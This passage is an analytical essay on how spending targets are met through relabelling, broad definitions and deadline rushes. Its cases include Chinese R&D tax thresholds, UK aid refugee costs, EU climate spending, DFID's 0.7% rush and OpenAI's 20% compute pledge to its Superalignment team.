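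The lower rate applied to a firm's whole profit, so a firm could gain a lot by reaching the threshold. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, spends 6 million of that (2%) on research and makes a profit of 30 million. After tax at 25%, it keeps 22.5 million. If it spends another 3 million on research to reach 3%, its profit falls to 27 million, but at the lower rate of 15% it keeps 22.95 million. It keeps more even if the research is worthless. If it instead relabels 3 million of travel and office costs as research, its profit stays at 30 million and it keeps 25.5 million.

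*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. If firms had ignored the tax cut, there would have been steadily fewer firms at each higher ratio of research spending to sales. Instead, the number of firms spiked at 3%, 4% and 6%, and each spike appeared only among firms of the size that faced that threshold. In 2006 and 2007, when every firm faced a 5% threshold, the only spike was at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before the reform and did not cluster at any ratio. They clustered at 3% after the reform removed those rates.

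Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms that were too far from the threshold to respond to it, and used the curve to estimate how many firms would have reported each level of research without the tax cut. They estimated that in 2011 the programme raised average reported research, as a share of sales, by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones.

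The next question was how much of this was research. Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. Relabelling a manager's salary as R&D is much safer than inventing research invoices, because the tax authority has records of a firm's transactions with suppliers. If firms were relabelling, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did. The drop was 0.8% of sales among large firms, about a quarter of the R&D spending they needed to qualify. It was 1.3% among medium-sized firms and 1.4% among small ones. Reported sales did not drop at the threshold, so firms do not seem to have lowered their sales figures to raise their ratio of R&D to sales.

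A fall in administrative costs does not prove relabelling. A firm might really have moved money from administration to research, or started to count research that it used to book as overheads. But when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the fall was genuine, their other estimates hardly changed.

They then built a model in which each firm decides whether to aim for the threshold and how much of the gap to fill with real research. The model includes a cost of relabelling, which represents the chance of getting caught and the punishment. They adjusted the model until its simulated firms reproduced the spike, the drop in office costs and the differences in productivity between firms. In the fitted model, relabelling made up an average of 24.2% of reported R&D among large firms that responded to the programme. The share ranged from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth.

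That figure is a share of all reported research, not of the increase. Suppose a firm reports 100 units of research, of which 24 are relabelled and 76 are real. According to the model, the programme raised real research by 16.4% at the median responding firm, so without the programme the firm would have done about 65 units. Its reported research has therefore risen by 35 units, but only 11 units of that rise are real. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that more than half of the reported rise at such firms was relabelling. An earlier article under the same title by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a simpler comparison and put relabelling at 45% of the increase.

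Even so, the programme did produce some real research, which may have been worth the money. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real R&D makes a firm 9% more productive. They calculate that the programme at least breaks even in social welfare if, when all firms that do research double it, the spread of ideas makes each firm at least a further 6.9% more productive. Earlier studies of other countries put that effect at around 20%.

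### Housing refugees with the aid budget

A government can use domestic spending to meet an aid target without misreporting anything. The donors' rules let it count some of the cost of feeding and housing refugees and asylum seekers during their first year in the country, on the grounds that helping refugees is humanitarian work wherever they are. But Britain would have to house most of these people even without an aid target, so little of this spending is additional.

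*Watchdog warns UK refugee costs could absorb one-fifth of reduced aid budget*, from Britain's Independent Commission for Aid Impact, puts UK refugee costs at £628 million in 2020 and £4.3 billion in 2023. They have fallen since, according to the official figures in FCDO's *Statistics on International Development* (2026) and the previous year's edition. The Home Office, which runs the asylum system, accounts for most of these costs. The 2023 share in the table comes from The Canary, a news site that reported the official data.

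| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total British aid | £15,344m | £14,082m | £13,036m |
| Refugee costs in Britain | £4,274m | £2,827m | £2,395m |
| Refugee costs as share of aid | 28% | 20% | 18% |
| Home Office share of aid | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| Aid without refugee costs | £11,070m | £11,255m | £10,641m |

The headline total can mislead in either direction. Britain's reported aid fell by almost £1.3 billion in 2024, but aid excluding refugee costs rose slightly. In 2025 Britain reported giving 0.43% of its national income as aid, but Bond (2026), a network of British aid organisations, puts the figure at 0.35% without refugee costs.

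In most countries, generous counting of refugee costs only makes the donor look better, but in Britain it also reduced aid spending abroad. ICAI's 2023 review, *UK aid to refugees in the UK*, explains that Britain was the only major donor to set a ceiling on its annual aid budget. FCDO, the foreign and aid ministry, had to adjust its own spending at the end of each year so that total aid came to 0.5% of national income. If the Home Office spent another £100 million on hotels, FCDO had to cut £100 million from its programmes.

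In July 2022 FCDO stopped all "non-essential" aid spending for about four months because refugee costs were rising fast and the Home Office could not forecast them accurately. The Chancellor added £2.5 billion over two years, but the development minister still expected 30% cuts to programmes in individual countries. ICAI linked the squeeze to Britain's limited response to the floods in Pakistan and the drought in the Horn of Africa.

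The arrangement also gave the Home Office little reason to save money, and one person ICAI interviewed called it a blank cheque. A hotel place cost £120 per person per night, including meals, compared with £18 for longer-term housing. Home Office officials told ICAI that they did pay attention to value for money and that the alternative to hotels was widespread homelessness. That may have been true on any given night, but a department paying for the hotels from its own budget would have had a stronger reason to find houses and process claims sooner.

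Government departments classified the costs themselves, and they estimated part of the total with a model instead of adding up actual bills. ICAI thought this method seemed to follow the donors' guidance but risked overstating the total. Under the same guidance, Australia and Luxembourg counted no refugee costs, and Austria, Belgium, Canada, France and Iceland counted some items more conservatively than Britain. In March 2026 ICAI's *Management of the official development assistance spending target* concluded that Britain had used an "expansive interpretation" that stayed broadly within the guidance.

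In 2023, ICAI recommended that the government consider capping the share of aid spent on refugees in Britain, or setting a minimum for FCDO's aid spending, and that it adopt a more conservative way of counting. The government of the day rejected the cap and the new method, and its successor had not revisited that decision when EIN, an immigration information service, published an account of the dispute. However, in its response to the 2026 review, the UK government said that each department now manages its own aid allocation, so swings in refugee costs no longer affect FCDO's spending. This is an improvement for FCDO's programmes, but the refugee costs still count as aid.

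### The EU's climate fifth

The European Union promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014 to 2020 budget on climate action. In June 2021 the European Commission announced that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%, according to Agence Europe's *EU's 2014-2020 budget contribution to climate action was insufficient and overestimated*. The European Court of Auditors estimated in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that this figure was at least €72 billion too high. That leaves at most €144 billion, or about 13% of the budget.

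Simon (2022) reported in *EU spending on climate action 'overstated' by €72 billion, auditors say* that almost €60 billion of the overstatement was in farming. The Commission had counted roughly €108 billion of farm spending, about half of its climate total, so the auditors rejected more than half of the farm spending. They rejected about a ninth of everything else, and also found the contributions of rail, electricity and biomass somewhat exaggerated.

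A payment to a farmer can support an income, keep land in production and protect the soil, so somebody has to decide how much of it to count as climate spending. An official might count 40 of every 100 euros where an auditor would count 15. Both figures rest on judgement, and the difference between them involves no fraud and does not change what the farmer receives.

The auditors did have evidence that the Commission's judgement was too generous, since farm emissions had not decreased. Emissions might have risen without the money, but this is still a poor result for around €100 billion of climate spending. The auditors also found that some of the spending the Commission had reported might never have taken place, an error that is easier to correct than a disputed definition.

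The audit appeared more than a year after the budget period had ended, too late to redirect any of the money. The Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 9/2022 by the European Court of Auditors* (2022) set out the member states' formal conclusions on it in October 2022, when the next budget, for 2021 to 2027, was already running. The Commission had proposed better reporting methods for the new budget, but the auditors thought most of the old problems remained, according to EUbusiness. They were also concerned about the large recovery fund the EU had created in 2020, because the link between its payments and its climate goals was unclear.

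### The bridge to Sicily

NATO's 5% target lets members count up to 1.5% of GDP in related spending, on top of the 3.5% for core defence. *In Italy, a bridge to Sicily may offer piece to NATO spending* (Defense News, 2025) puts Italy's 1.5% at about €30 billion a year. The government was about to approve a €13.5 billion suspension bridge over the Strait of Messina, which Italian politicians had wanted for decades. Experts told Defense News that defining the bridge as defence spending could help Italy towards the target.

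The Italian government presented the bridge as a possible corridor for moving troops and equipment to NATO's southern flank when it approved the project in August 2025. Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, objected in September, saying in an interview reported by Il Sole 24 Ore that the target was not about "bridges that have no strategic military value" and that the alliance now had ways to monitor what members counted. Italy's infrastructure ministry replied that the project would use no defence funds, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

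The ministry's answer left the question open, because the 1.5% category exists partly for spending outside defence budgets. But Defence24's *A dream for Berlusconi and a challenge for Meloni* reports that Italy dropped its plan to classify the bridge as a military asset after the ambassador criticised it. If so, one ally's public objection stopped the relabelling before it entered the accounts, something no auditor managed to do for the EU's climate budget. Italy had not built the bridge when the article was published.

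The dispute attracted more attention than the sum deserved. Spread over ten years, the bridge would have cost €1.35 billion a year, less than 5% of what Italy could count as related spending. A larger item followed in 2026, when Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told parliament that Italy would spend about 2.8% of national output on defence and security that year, an increase of 0.71 percentage points. On Defense News's figures, 0.71% of output is about €14 billion, slightly more than the bridge's total cost. *Italy's Meloni urges NATO rethink on defence spending as Rome lifts outlays* (Balmer, 2026) reports that most of the increase would come from domestic security, including some police duties. If the police were already doing this work, that part of the increase will make no difference to Italy's defences.

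Brookings' *Europe's difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending* predicted this, warning that governments with weak finances might pass off already planned spending as military. Italy's pledge still had some substance. IAI, an Italian research institute that calls the bridge militarily irrelevant to NATO, thinks allies would be unlikely to accept further recounting towards the 3.5%. It also thinks American pressure pushed Rome into unpopular military spending decisions that it had long put off.

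### Do broad definitions buy support?

Defenders of broad definitions can argue that governments would not agree to a target without them. A finance minister who has to pay for refugees anyway may accept a 0.5% aid target if those costs count, and refuse it if they don't. NATO allies that would not have promised 5% for their armed forces could promise 3.5% and count spending on roads and networks toward the rest. On this view, auditors can deal with the worst abuses later.

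A broad definition of aid can lead to more spending abroad, but this depends on what the government would have agreed to under a narrow one. Suppose a broad target of 0.5% includes refugee costs of 0.1%, which leaves 0.4% for aid abroad. If the same government would have accepted only 0.3% under a narrow definition, the broad one has raised aid abroad by a third. But if refugee costs rise to 0.2% after the target is agreed and the government still holds the total at 0.5%, aid abroad falls to 0.3% and the gain disappears.

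Something like this happened in Britain, where refugee costs came to about £8 billion in 2022 and 2023 together, compared with just over £2 billion for two years at the 2021 level. The Chancellor's extra £2.5 billion covered less than half of the increase, and programmes abroad had to absorb much of the rest. A narrower definition of aid would not necessarily have protected the whole sum, because the Treasury might have cut aid anyway to pay for the hotels, but it would at least have forced ministers to announce the cut instead of letting it happen through the accounts. Other ministries had already claimed part of the protected aid budget, and it isn't obvious that their support saved it when the government cut aid in 2021 and again in 2025.

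NATO's target is better designed than the aid target because it puts loosely defined spending in a separate category. Even if a government counts bridges in that category, they don't count towards the 3.5% target for core defence. Donors could do the same by setting a target for aid spent abroad and reporting refugee costs separately. Britain already publishes separate figures, which show that its aid was 0.43% of national income with refugee costs and 0.35% without them.

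### What auditors can fix

The four cases differ in who could challenge the numbers and what happened when they did.

| | Who classified the spending | Who checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese R&D | The firms | Two national ministries and the tax bureau | Relabelling continued, though auditing probably limited it |
| British refugee costs | Government departments | ICAI | Budgets separated; the method of counting stayed |
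| EU climate spending | The European Commission | European Court of Auditors | New reporting methods, with most problems remaining |
| Messina bridge | The Italian government | Other NATO allies | Italy reportedly dropped the military label |

Auditors are most effective when someone has broken a clear rule, such as by counting an office salary as research or counting money that was never spent as climate action. They can do much less when the rule is too loose. ICAI could say that Britain's reading of the refugee rules was expansive, but it could not call the figures false. Anyone auditing a company's spending on AI safety without an agreed definition of safety work would face the same difficulty.

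To deter relabelling, an audit also needs a penalty that outweighs the gain. If auditors examine one firm in five and always detect relabelling, the Chinese firm that saves 3 million yuan by relabelling its office costs has a four in five chance of keeping the money, which is worth 2.4 million on average. If it must repay the tax when caught, the additional fine has to exceed 12 million for relabelling to lose money on average. Public bodies rarely face comparable penalties. The Commission received a critical report, and the British government could choose which parts of ICAI's advice to accept.

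Checking costs money too, and it works better when there are few claims to check. InnoCom firms had to apply for their status and pass a special audit, so inspectors could focus on a limited group. Chen and colleagues compared this with an ordinary tax credit, which any firm doing research could claim. They measured the percentage of tax revenue the government gives up for each 1% increase in real research.

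| | Tax revenue given up per 1% more real research |
|---|---|
| InnoCom, with 24% relabelling | 2.5% |
| Tax credit, with no relabelling | About 0.15% |
| Tax credit, with 24% relabelling | 4.1% |

The tax credit is far cheaper if firms don't relabel, but much more expensive if they relabel as much as they did under InnoCom, because the government then pays for a lot of office costs renamed as research and gets very little extra research. The two schemes cost the same when relabelling under the credit is about 14%. A government that can afford to audit every claimant well should therefore choose the credit, and one that can't may do better with a threshold that fewer firms try to reach.

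In the model, a larger reward also increases relabelling. When the threshold is 6% of sales, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raises the relabelled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. A more generous reward draws in firms with few good research projects, which have the most to gain from renaming what they already do. A government that raises the reward for meeting a target without paying for more inspectors should expect a smaller share of the reported money to be real.

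## Do deadlines and minimum shares lead to waste?

Spending can be real, count correctly towards a target and still achieve less than it should. A deadline can push officials to pay for whatever is ready in time, and a minimum share can make it worthwhile to let costs rise. American researchers have found evidence of both. British auditors studied the rush to meet the aid target more closely and showed how it narrowed officials' choices, but not how much money it wasted.

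### Reaching 0.7% by 31 December

In 2013 the British government wanted aid to reach 0.7% of national income without going much above it. DFID, then the aid ministry, spent 88% of the total and had to adjust its spending to what other departments spent. According to *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, DFID aimed for 0.703%. That left a margin of about £50 million on £11.4 billion.

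DFID's budget had just risen by nearly a third, from £7.9 billion to £10.4 billion. In March 2013, the projects it had approved, was considering or was still designing would together have used only 95% of the new budget. By May it expected British aid to fall £482 million short for the year, so it gave each of its teams a target for spending by December. Over the following months it moved money in both directions.

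| What DFID did | Amount | Effect on 2013 aid | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started, extended or brought forward projects | About £800m (auditors' estimate) | Up | Less choice of projects and partners |
| Issued a promise of money to the World Bank early | £220m | Up | None, as the cash was due on the same dates |
| Agreed with CDC, the state's development investor, to delay a payment | About £50m | Down | A fund manager waited until 2 January |
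| Left invoices until January | £61m | Down | Some suppliers waited longer |
| Made extra payments in the last ten days of December | £95m | Up | Included relief for the Philippines and Yemen |
| Postponed work planned for early 2014 | About £250m | None | Mostly short delays |

At the start of December, DFID thought it might overshoot, which is why CDC held back its payment. On 20 December new statistics suggested that national income was higher than expected. That raised the amount needed to reach 0.7%, so DFID hurried money out again. It made 40% of its payments for the year in November and December, an average of 20% a month, compared with 6% a month from January to October. In the last two months of 2012 the share was 29%. Part of the peak was routine, because some large payments to international bodies always fall due in December.

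DFID could not know precisely how much it had to spend to reach 0.7% of national income, because the amount depended on how statisticians measured the economy. In October 2014 it published four figures for the previous year's aid, ranging from 0.67% to 0.72% depending on the method. On the newest method, 0.7% would have been about £11.9 billion, £440 million more than Britain had spent. DFID judged itself by the older method, which was fair because the Treasury had used it to set DFID's budget. But officials had spent December steering aid spending to within £50 million of the target, when a change of method could move the target by hundreds of millions.

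### What the rush did to the choice of projects

The auditors looked at nine large projects that DFID teams started or extended in the second half of 2013, worth £225 million that year. About half of the money went to humanitarian relief, which normally made up a much smaller part of DFID's work (16% of its direct aid in the 2013–14 financial year). International organisations ran eight of the projects and had a role in the ninth.

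Teams had little choice about this. DFID had been encouraging them to consider hiring contractors, but the time it took to award a major contract had risen by about 50 days, or a third, which implies it took roughly 200 days. A team that began looking for a contractor in July could not have expected to pay one by December, but it could send money to a UN agency it already worked with.

It is harder to say whether this was wasteful, because the auditors did not assess the value for money of individual changes. They found that teams had followed the usual approval procedures, and they found no cases of DFID paying recipients before they needed the money. Emergency relief can also be some of the best aid, and the Philippines did need help that December. The evidence shows that officials chose from fewer options than they would have had with more time. That probably lowered the average quality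 of what they bought, but nobody has measured by how much.

The rush also created problems for the next year. In June 2014 DFID expected to fall about £800 million short of that year's target. Roughly a fifth of the shortfall arose because DFID had cut back its work at the start of the year to stay within budget, and about half came from lower spending by others. DFID responded by bringing forward £450 million of spending from early 2015 and £300 million from the financial year after that.

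The early promise to the World Bank was a promissory note, a legally binding commitment to pay later. Under donors' rules, such a note counts as aid when a government issues it, typically two years before the recipient cashes it. Notes made up 19% of DFID's aid in 2013. They do little harm to projects, and may help them, because an organisation that holds one can sign agreements with its own partners. But they let a government reach 0.7% with money it hasn't yet handed over. Uncashed British notes grew from £4.3 billion in March 2014 to £8.7 billion in December 2016. *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017), a follow-up report by the National Audit Office, warned that continued growth could undermine the target's credibility.

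### Later years went better

By 2017 DFID had largely fixed its own problem. In each year from 2014 to 2016 it had more projects ready than it could afford, which let it choose among them. It also spread its payments more evenly over the year.

Other departments then had the same experience as DFID. The government's 2015 aid strategy gave them larger aid budgets, and the Treasury received 61 bids worth £18 billion from 12 departments. The Treasury asked what each project was for and whether it counted as aid, but not whether the department had the people to run it. Of the 11 departments and funds that the National Audit Office examined, five spent more than half of their 2016 aid budget in the last three months of the year. Only two could forecast in August what they would spend in those months to within 10%.

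The Treasury had made this worse by telling departments to spend 90% of their aid money for the financial year by the end of December. The British financial year starts in April, so a department that spent evenly would have reached only 75% by then. The Treasury relaxed the rule in August 2016 because some departments could not meet it.

The most favourable verdict came from ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog. *Management of the 0.7% ODA spending target* (2020) covers 2013 to 2019 and finds that the government had become increasingly effective at managing the target and coordinating departments. HM Treasury and FCDO replied that the review had recognised their progress in reducing the risk of poor value for money. Neither was neutral, but their account is consistent with what the auditors found at DFID.

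DFID's improvement suggests that the speed of the first increase caused much of the trouble. If the annual deadline alone had been to blame, DFID should have kept struggling every December. ICAI's *Rapid Review* reports that Britain held aid at 0.56% of national income from 2010 to 2012 and then raised it to 0.7% in a single year. A House of Lords committee had warned about such a rapid rise in 2012, and it was right to worry. A steadier increase would have given officials more time to prepare projects, though it would also have cost the Treasury more in 2011 and 2012.

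ICAI's main reservation was about sudden economic shocks, and the pandemic had just caused one. National income fell in 2020, so 0.7% of it became a smaller sum and the government cut aid in the middle of the year. ICAI's *Management of the 0.7% ODA spending target in 2020* (2021) reports that the government met the target, but that its "cut once, cut deep" approach made the cuts to bilateral aid more drastic than necessary. Here the deadline harmed existing projects instead of leading to spending on poor new ones, but only because ministers treated 0.7% as a ceiling. If they had treated it simply as a minimum, they could have kept the projects going and reported a slightly higher share.

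The government cut the target to 0.5% even though management had improved. Devex noted that ICAI published its 2020 findings a day before the spending review at which ministers announced the cut.

### The last week of the American financial year

British auditors described a rush but did not compare the quality of hurried and unhurried spending. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) makes that comparison for American federal contracts. The agencies had no spending target, but many lost any money they had not committed by the end of the financial year, which gave them a similar reason to hurry.

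Agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. That week accounted for almost 9% of the year's spending, compared with about 2% if spending had been even.

A late surge in spending is not necessarily wasteful, because a careful manager may hold money back for emergencies and spend it on something useful if none comes. If that were the whole explanation, late projects should be about as good as the others. Liebman and Mahoney found that government IT projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings.

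This is the best evidence that deadlines lower quality, although it covers only one kind of purchase. A large IT system needs careful specification, so haste may harm it more than an order for office furniture or a grant to a relief agency with its own staff and plans. I expect the harm to rushed aid programmes to fall between these extremes, with the least harm to emergency relief and the most to complex new projects.

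### When higher costs help to meet a minimum share

A minimum share can cause waste even without a deadline, because it measures what an organisation spends, not what it gets for the money. American health insurance is a good test. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care for individual customers and small groups, and 85% for large groups, or refund the difference. Healthcare Economist's *What was the impact of regulating markups for US health insurance?* (2023) gives the example of an insurer that charges $100, pays out $75 in care and owes its customers $5. Lawmakers hoped the rule would give customers better value.

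But the insurer can instead let its medical bills rise to $80. Either way, it has $20 left for administration and profit. Paying a hospital $5 more for the same operation, or bargaining the price down by $5, therefore doesn't change what it keeps. If it can also raise its premiums, higher medical bills may let it keep more, because the rule limits its margin as a percentage but not in dollars. With bills of $88 and a premium of $110, it still meets the 80% rule and keeps $22.

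Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment. The rule required no change from insurers that already spent more than the minimum on care, but large changes from those far below it. If the rule raised costs, medical claims should have risen most among the insurers that started furthest below the minimum.

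Claims rose by almost exactly the amount needed to close the gap. In an earlier version, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017), claims rose 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums did not change. For the insurer in the example, a 7% rise would increase its bills from $75 to about $80, and its customers would get neither a refund nor a lower price.

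The share of premiums spent on care therefore rose, as lawmakers wanted, and by that measure alone the rule succeeded. Customers may have gained if the extra money bought more or better treatment. But it may only have paid doctors and hospitals higher prices for the same treatment. Cicala and colleagues do not claim that society as a whole was worse off. They point out that even if higher prices explained the whole increase, one would still have to count what insurers saved by bargaining less.

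An aid ministry has a weaker version of this incentive. It makes no profit, so it gains nothing by overpaying for a school. But if it has to spend a fixed sum by December, it doesn't gain from finding a cheaper school either, because it must then spend the savings on something else. Auditors can spot overpayment by comparing what different donors pay for similar things.

### Generous donors

Even the Center for Global Development post that argues against the 0.7% target accepts that the countries giving the largest share of their income in aid tend to give it well, citing work by the author's colleagues. Their commitment to development may explain both the amount and the quality, but their record makes it hard to argue that a rich country can't spend 0.7% well.

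These donors also have more room for error. In 2013 Norway gave 1.07% of its national income, Sweden 1.02%, Luxembourg 1.00% and Denmark 0.85%. Norway could have spent a third less and still passed 0.7%, while spending half a percent less would have put Britain below it. Norwegian officials didn't need to chase invoices in December to meet the UN target, though they might have needed to if their own government had set an exact, higher figure. The risk of waste seems to come more from having to hit an exact figure by a set date than from spending a lot.

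### Giving officials more time

The obvious remedy is to measure spending against the target over several years. The National Audit Office suggested in 2015 that Parliament consider a rolling three-year average, and noted that the 1970 UN resolution did not require donors to reach 0.7% every year. The example below assumes that national income stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Annual target | Three-year average of 0.7% |
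|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.70% | Met every year | Met |
| Projects run late in year 3 | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.66% | Missed in year 3 | Met |
| Projects run late in year 1 | 0.66% | 0.72% | 0.72% | Missed in year 1 | Met |
| Ministers put off the spending | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.90% | Missed in years 1 and 2 | Met, if year 3 happens |

Averaging the target over several years would have let DFID leave out weak projects in 2013 and make up the shortfall in 2014. It would also have removed the reason to hold back payments when a total looked slightly too high, because the excess would have counted in later years.

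The last row shows how averaging weakens accountability. Nobody can prove that the government has broken its promise until the third year is over, and by then a different minister may have inherited a target that requires a 50% increase in one year. That would cause a far worse rush than the one in 2013. Averaging gives the most freedom to ministers who always plan to spend more next year, the ones an annual target is meant to restrain.

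A rolling average that Parliament checks every year is stricter than one it checks every three years. A government that has given exactly 0.7% for two years has no surplus to offset a shortfall, so it fails if it gives 0.66% in the third. Building up a small surplus first is a sensible way to prepare for a bad year, but it requires ministers to stop treating 0.7% as a ceiling.

British law already allowed another kind of flexibility. Under the 2015 Act, ministers can attribute a missed target to the economy, the public finances or events abroad, and must describe the steps they have taken to meet it the following year. A minister who was £50 million short on 30 December could have used this provision instead of approving a hurried payment. But later governments have relied on it to stay below the target for years.

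The equivalent remedy for budgets that expire is to let agencies carry over unspent money. Suppose an agency has $10 million left in September. It can buy something now that is worth 60 cents for each dollar spent, or wait a few months for a project worth $1.20 per dollar. If the money expires, the agency will make the poor purchase, since 60 cents is better than nothing, but if it can keep the money, it will wait for the better project.

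But the agency will wait only if it trusts Congress not to take the money back. If the chance of that happening is more than 50%, waiting is worth less than 60 cents on average, and the agency will still buy the poor project. This is why Liebman and Mahoney want Congress to leave carried-over money alone and not to cut future budgets in response, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's business school. They accept that Congress would lose some control over spending and that officials might put off decisions, but think the gains are worth it.

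Carry-over would not be enough for an aid ministry with an annual target. Money kept until next year would not count towards this year's 0.7%, so officials would still have a reason to spend it by December. The ministry would need both carry-over and a target averaged over several years. To limit how much spending ministers could delay, a government could also set a lower minimum for each year. With a three-year average of 0.7% and an annual minimum of 0.65%, ministers could leave at most 0.8% for the third year. That would still be a rise of almost a quarter in one year, but a department with enough projects ready could probably manage it.

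## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In December 2013, British aid officials were looking for ways to spend more money. Ten years later, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers on superintelligent AI asked for computing power that the company had publicly promised, and people familiar with their work say that managers turned them down.

OpenAI worded its pledge loosely, the four years it covers run until July 2027, and the company does not appear to have published any figures on what it has delivered. These facts make the case a little more complicated than the simple broken promise described in most coverage.

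### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

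The denominator is ambiguous. "Secured" could mean only the chips running that day, or also capacity OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. Some readers assumed the broader meaning and took the pledge to be about a fifth of all the compute OpenAI then expected to have over the next four years.

The numerator is also unclear. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so many people assumed that the team would get all of the compute. Further down, OpenAI tied the compute to superintelligence alignment and said it expected "many teams to contribute". It described making current models such as ChatGPT safer, and dealing with misuse, bias and disinformation, as existing work that the new team would add to. The most natural reading is that the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it, and not for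 this existing safety work.

Public accounts of the pledge soon left out these qualifications. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

### How much compute that was

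The schedule was unclear partly because "compute" can mean machines or machine time. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and set aside a fifth of its machines for four years, its researchers would have 20 units every year. If it instead set aside 20 units of machine time for the whole period, they would have an average of 5 a year, perhaps with 1 or 2 a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources said there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

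The table compares these readings with the simpler promise that many people thought they had heard. It assumes that "secured" covers only the original 100 units and, for illustration, that OpenAI's total capacity triples every year. Percentages are shares of that year's total capacity.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
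| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |
| 20% of current capacity each year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The 20 units are a fifth of capacity in the first year but only 0.7% in the fourth. A fifth of OpenAI's compute every year would be ten times as much as the most generous of the three schedules provides, and 40 times as much as either of the others.

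OpenAI has grown fast enough to make this a real problem. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that its computing costs had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). On average, costs multiplied by about 2.3 each year. If capacity grew at the same rate, the 20 units would be about 1.7% of the total in the fourth year. Capacity has probably grown faster than costs, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

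OpenAI could reasonably argue for spending most of the compute late, because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. But that plan doesn't explain why managers would refuse the team's requests for compute in the first year, since the researchers presumably knew what their own plan required.

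### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn's article appeared a few days later. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between resets. Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team's regular budget never came close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

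The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after that, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was failing to deliver the promised compute even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was running the team.

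Leike publicly supported part of this account after he resigned, posting that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". In the posts that Kahn quotes, he does not say how much compute the team had.

Kahn's anonymous sources may well have exaggerated how badly OpenAI treated their team, which had just lost a budget fight, but they agreed that it got nowhere near a fifth of the 2023 compute. They also had good reasons to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so.

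The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The source who described the unclear metrics said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by thanking him and setting out their approach to safety, which relied on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn saw this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on more powerful future ones. OpenAI may have had good scientific reasons for the shift, but the point of committing compute in advance was to protect long-term research from such changes in priorities.

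### The answer to the Senate

In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators misdescribed the pledge by leaving out "secured to date", which made the promise much bigger, and by replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it much easier to keep. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

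Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. Because he answered yes, he did not have to give a percentage. He added that the commitment was always meant to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same claim the next day in a post reproduced by NDTV, but he did not mention, as Kwon had, that the pledge applied only to compute secured by 2023.

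| | What counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
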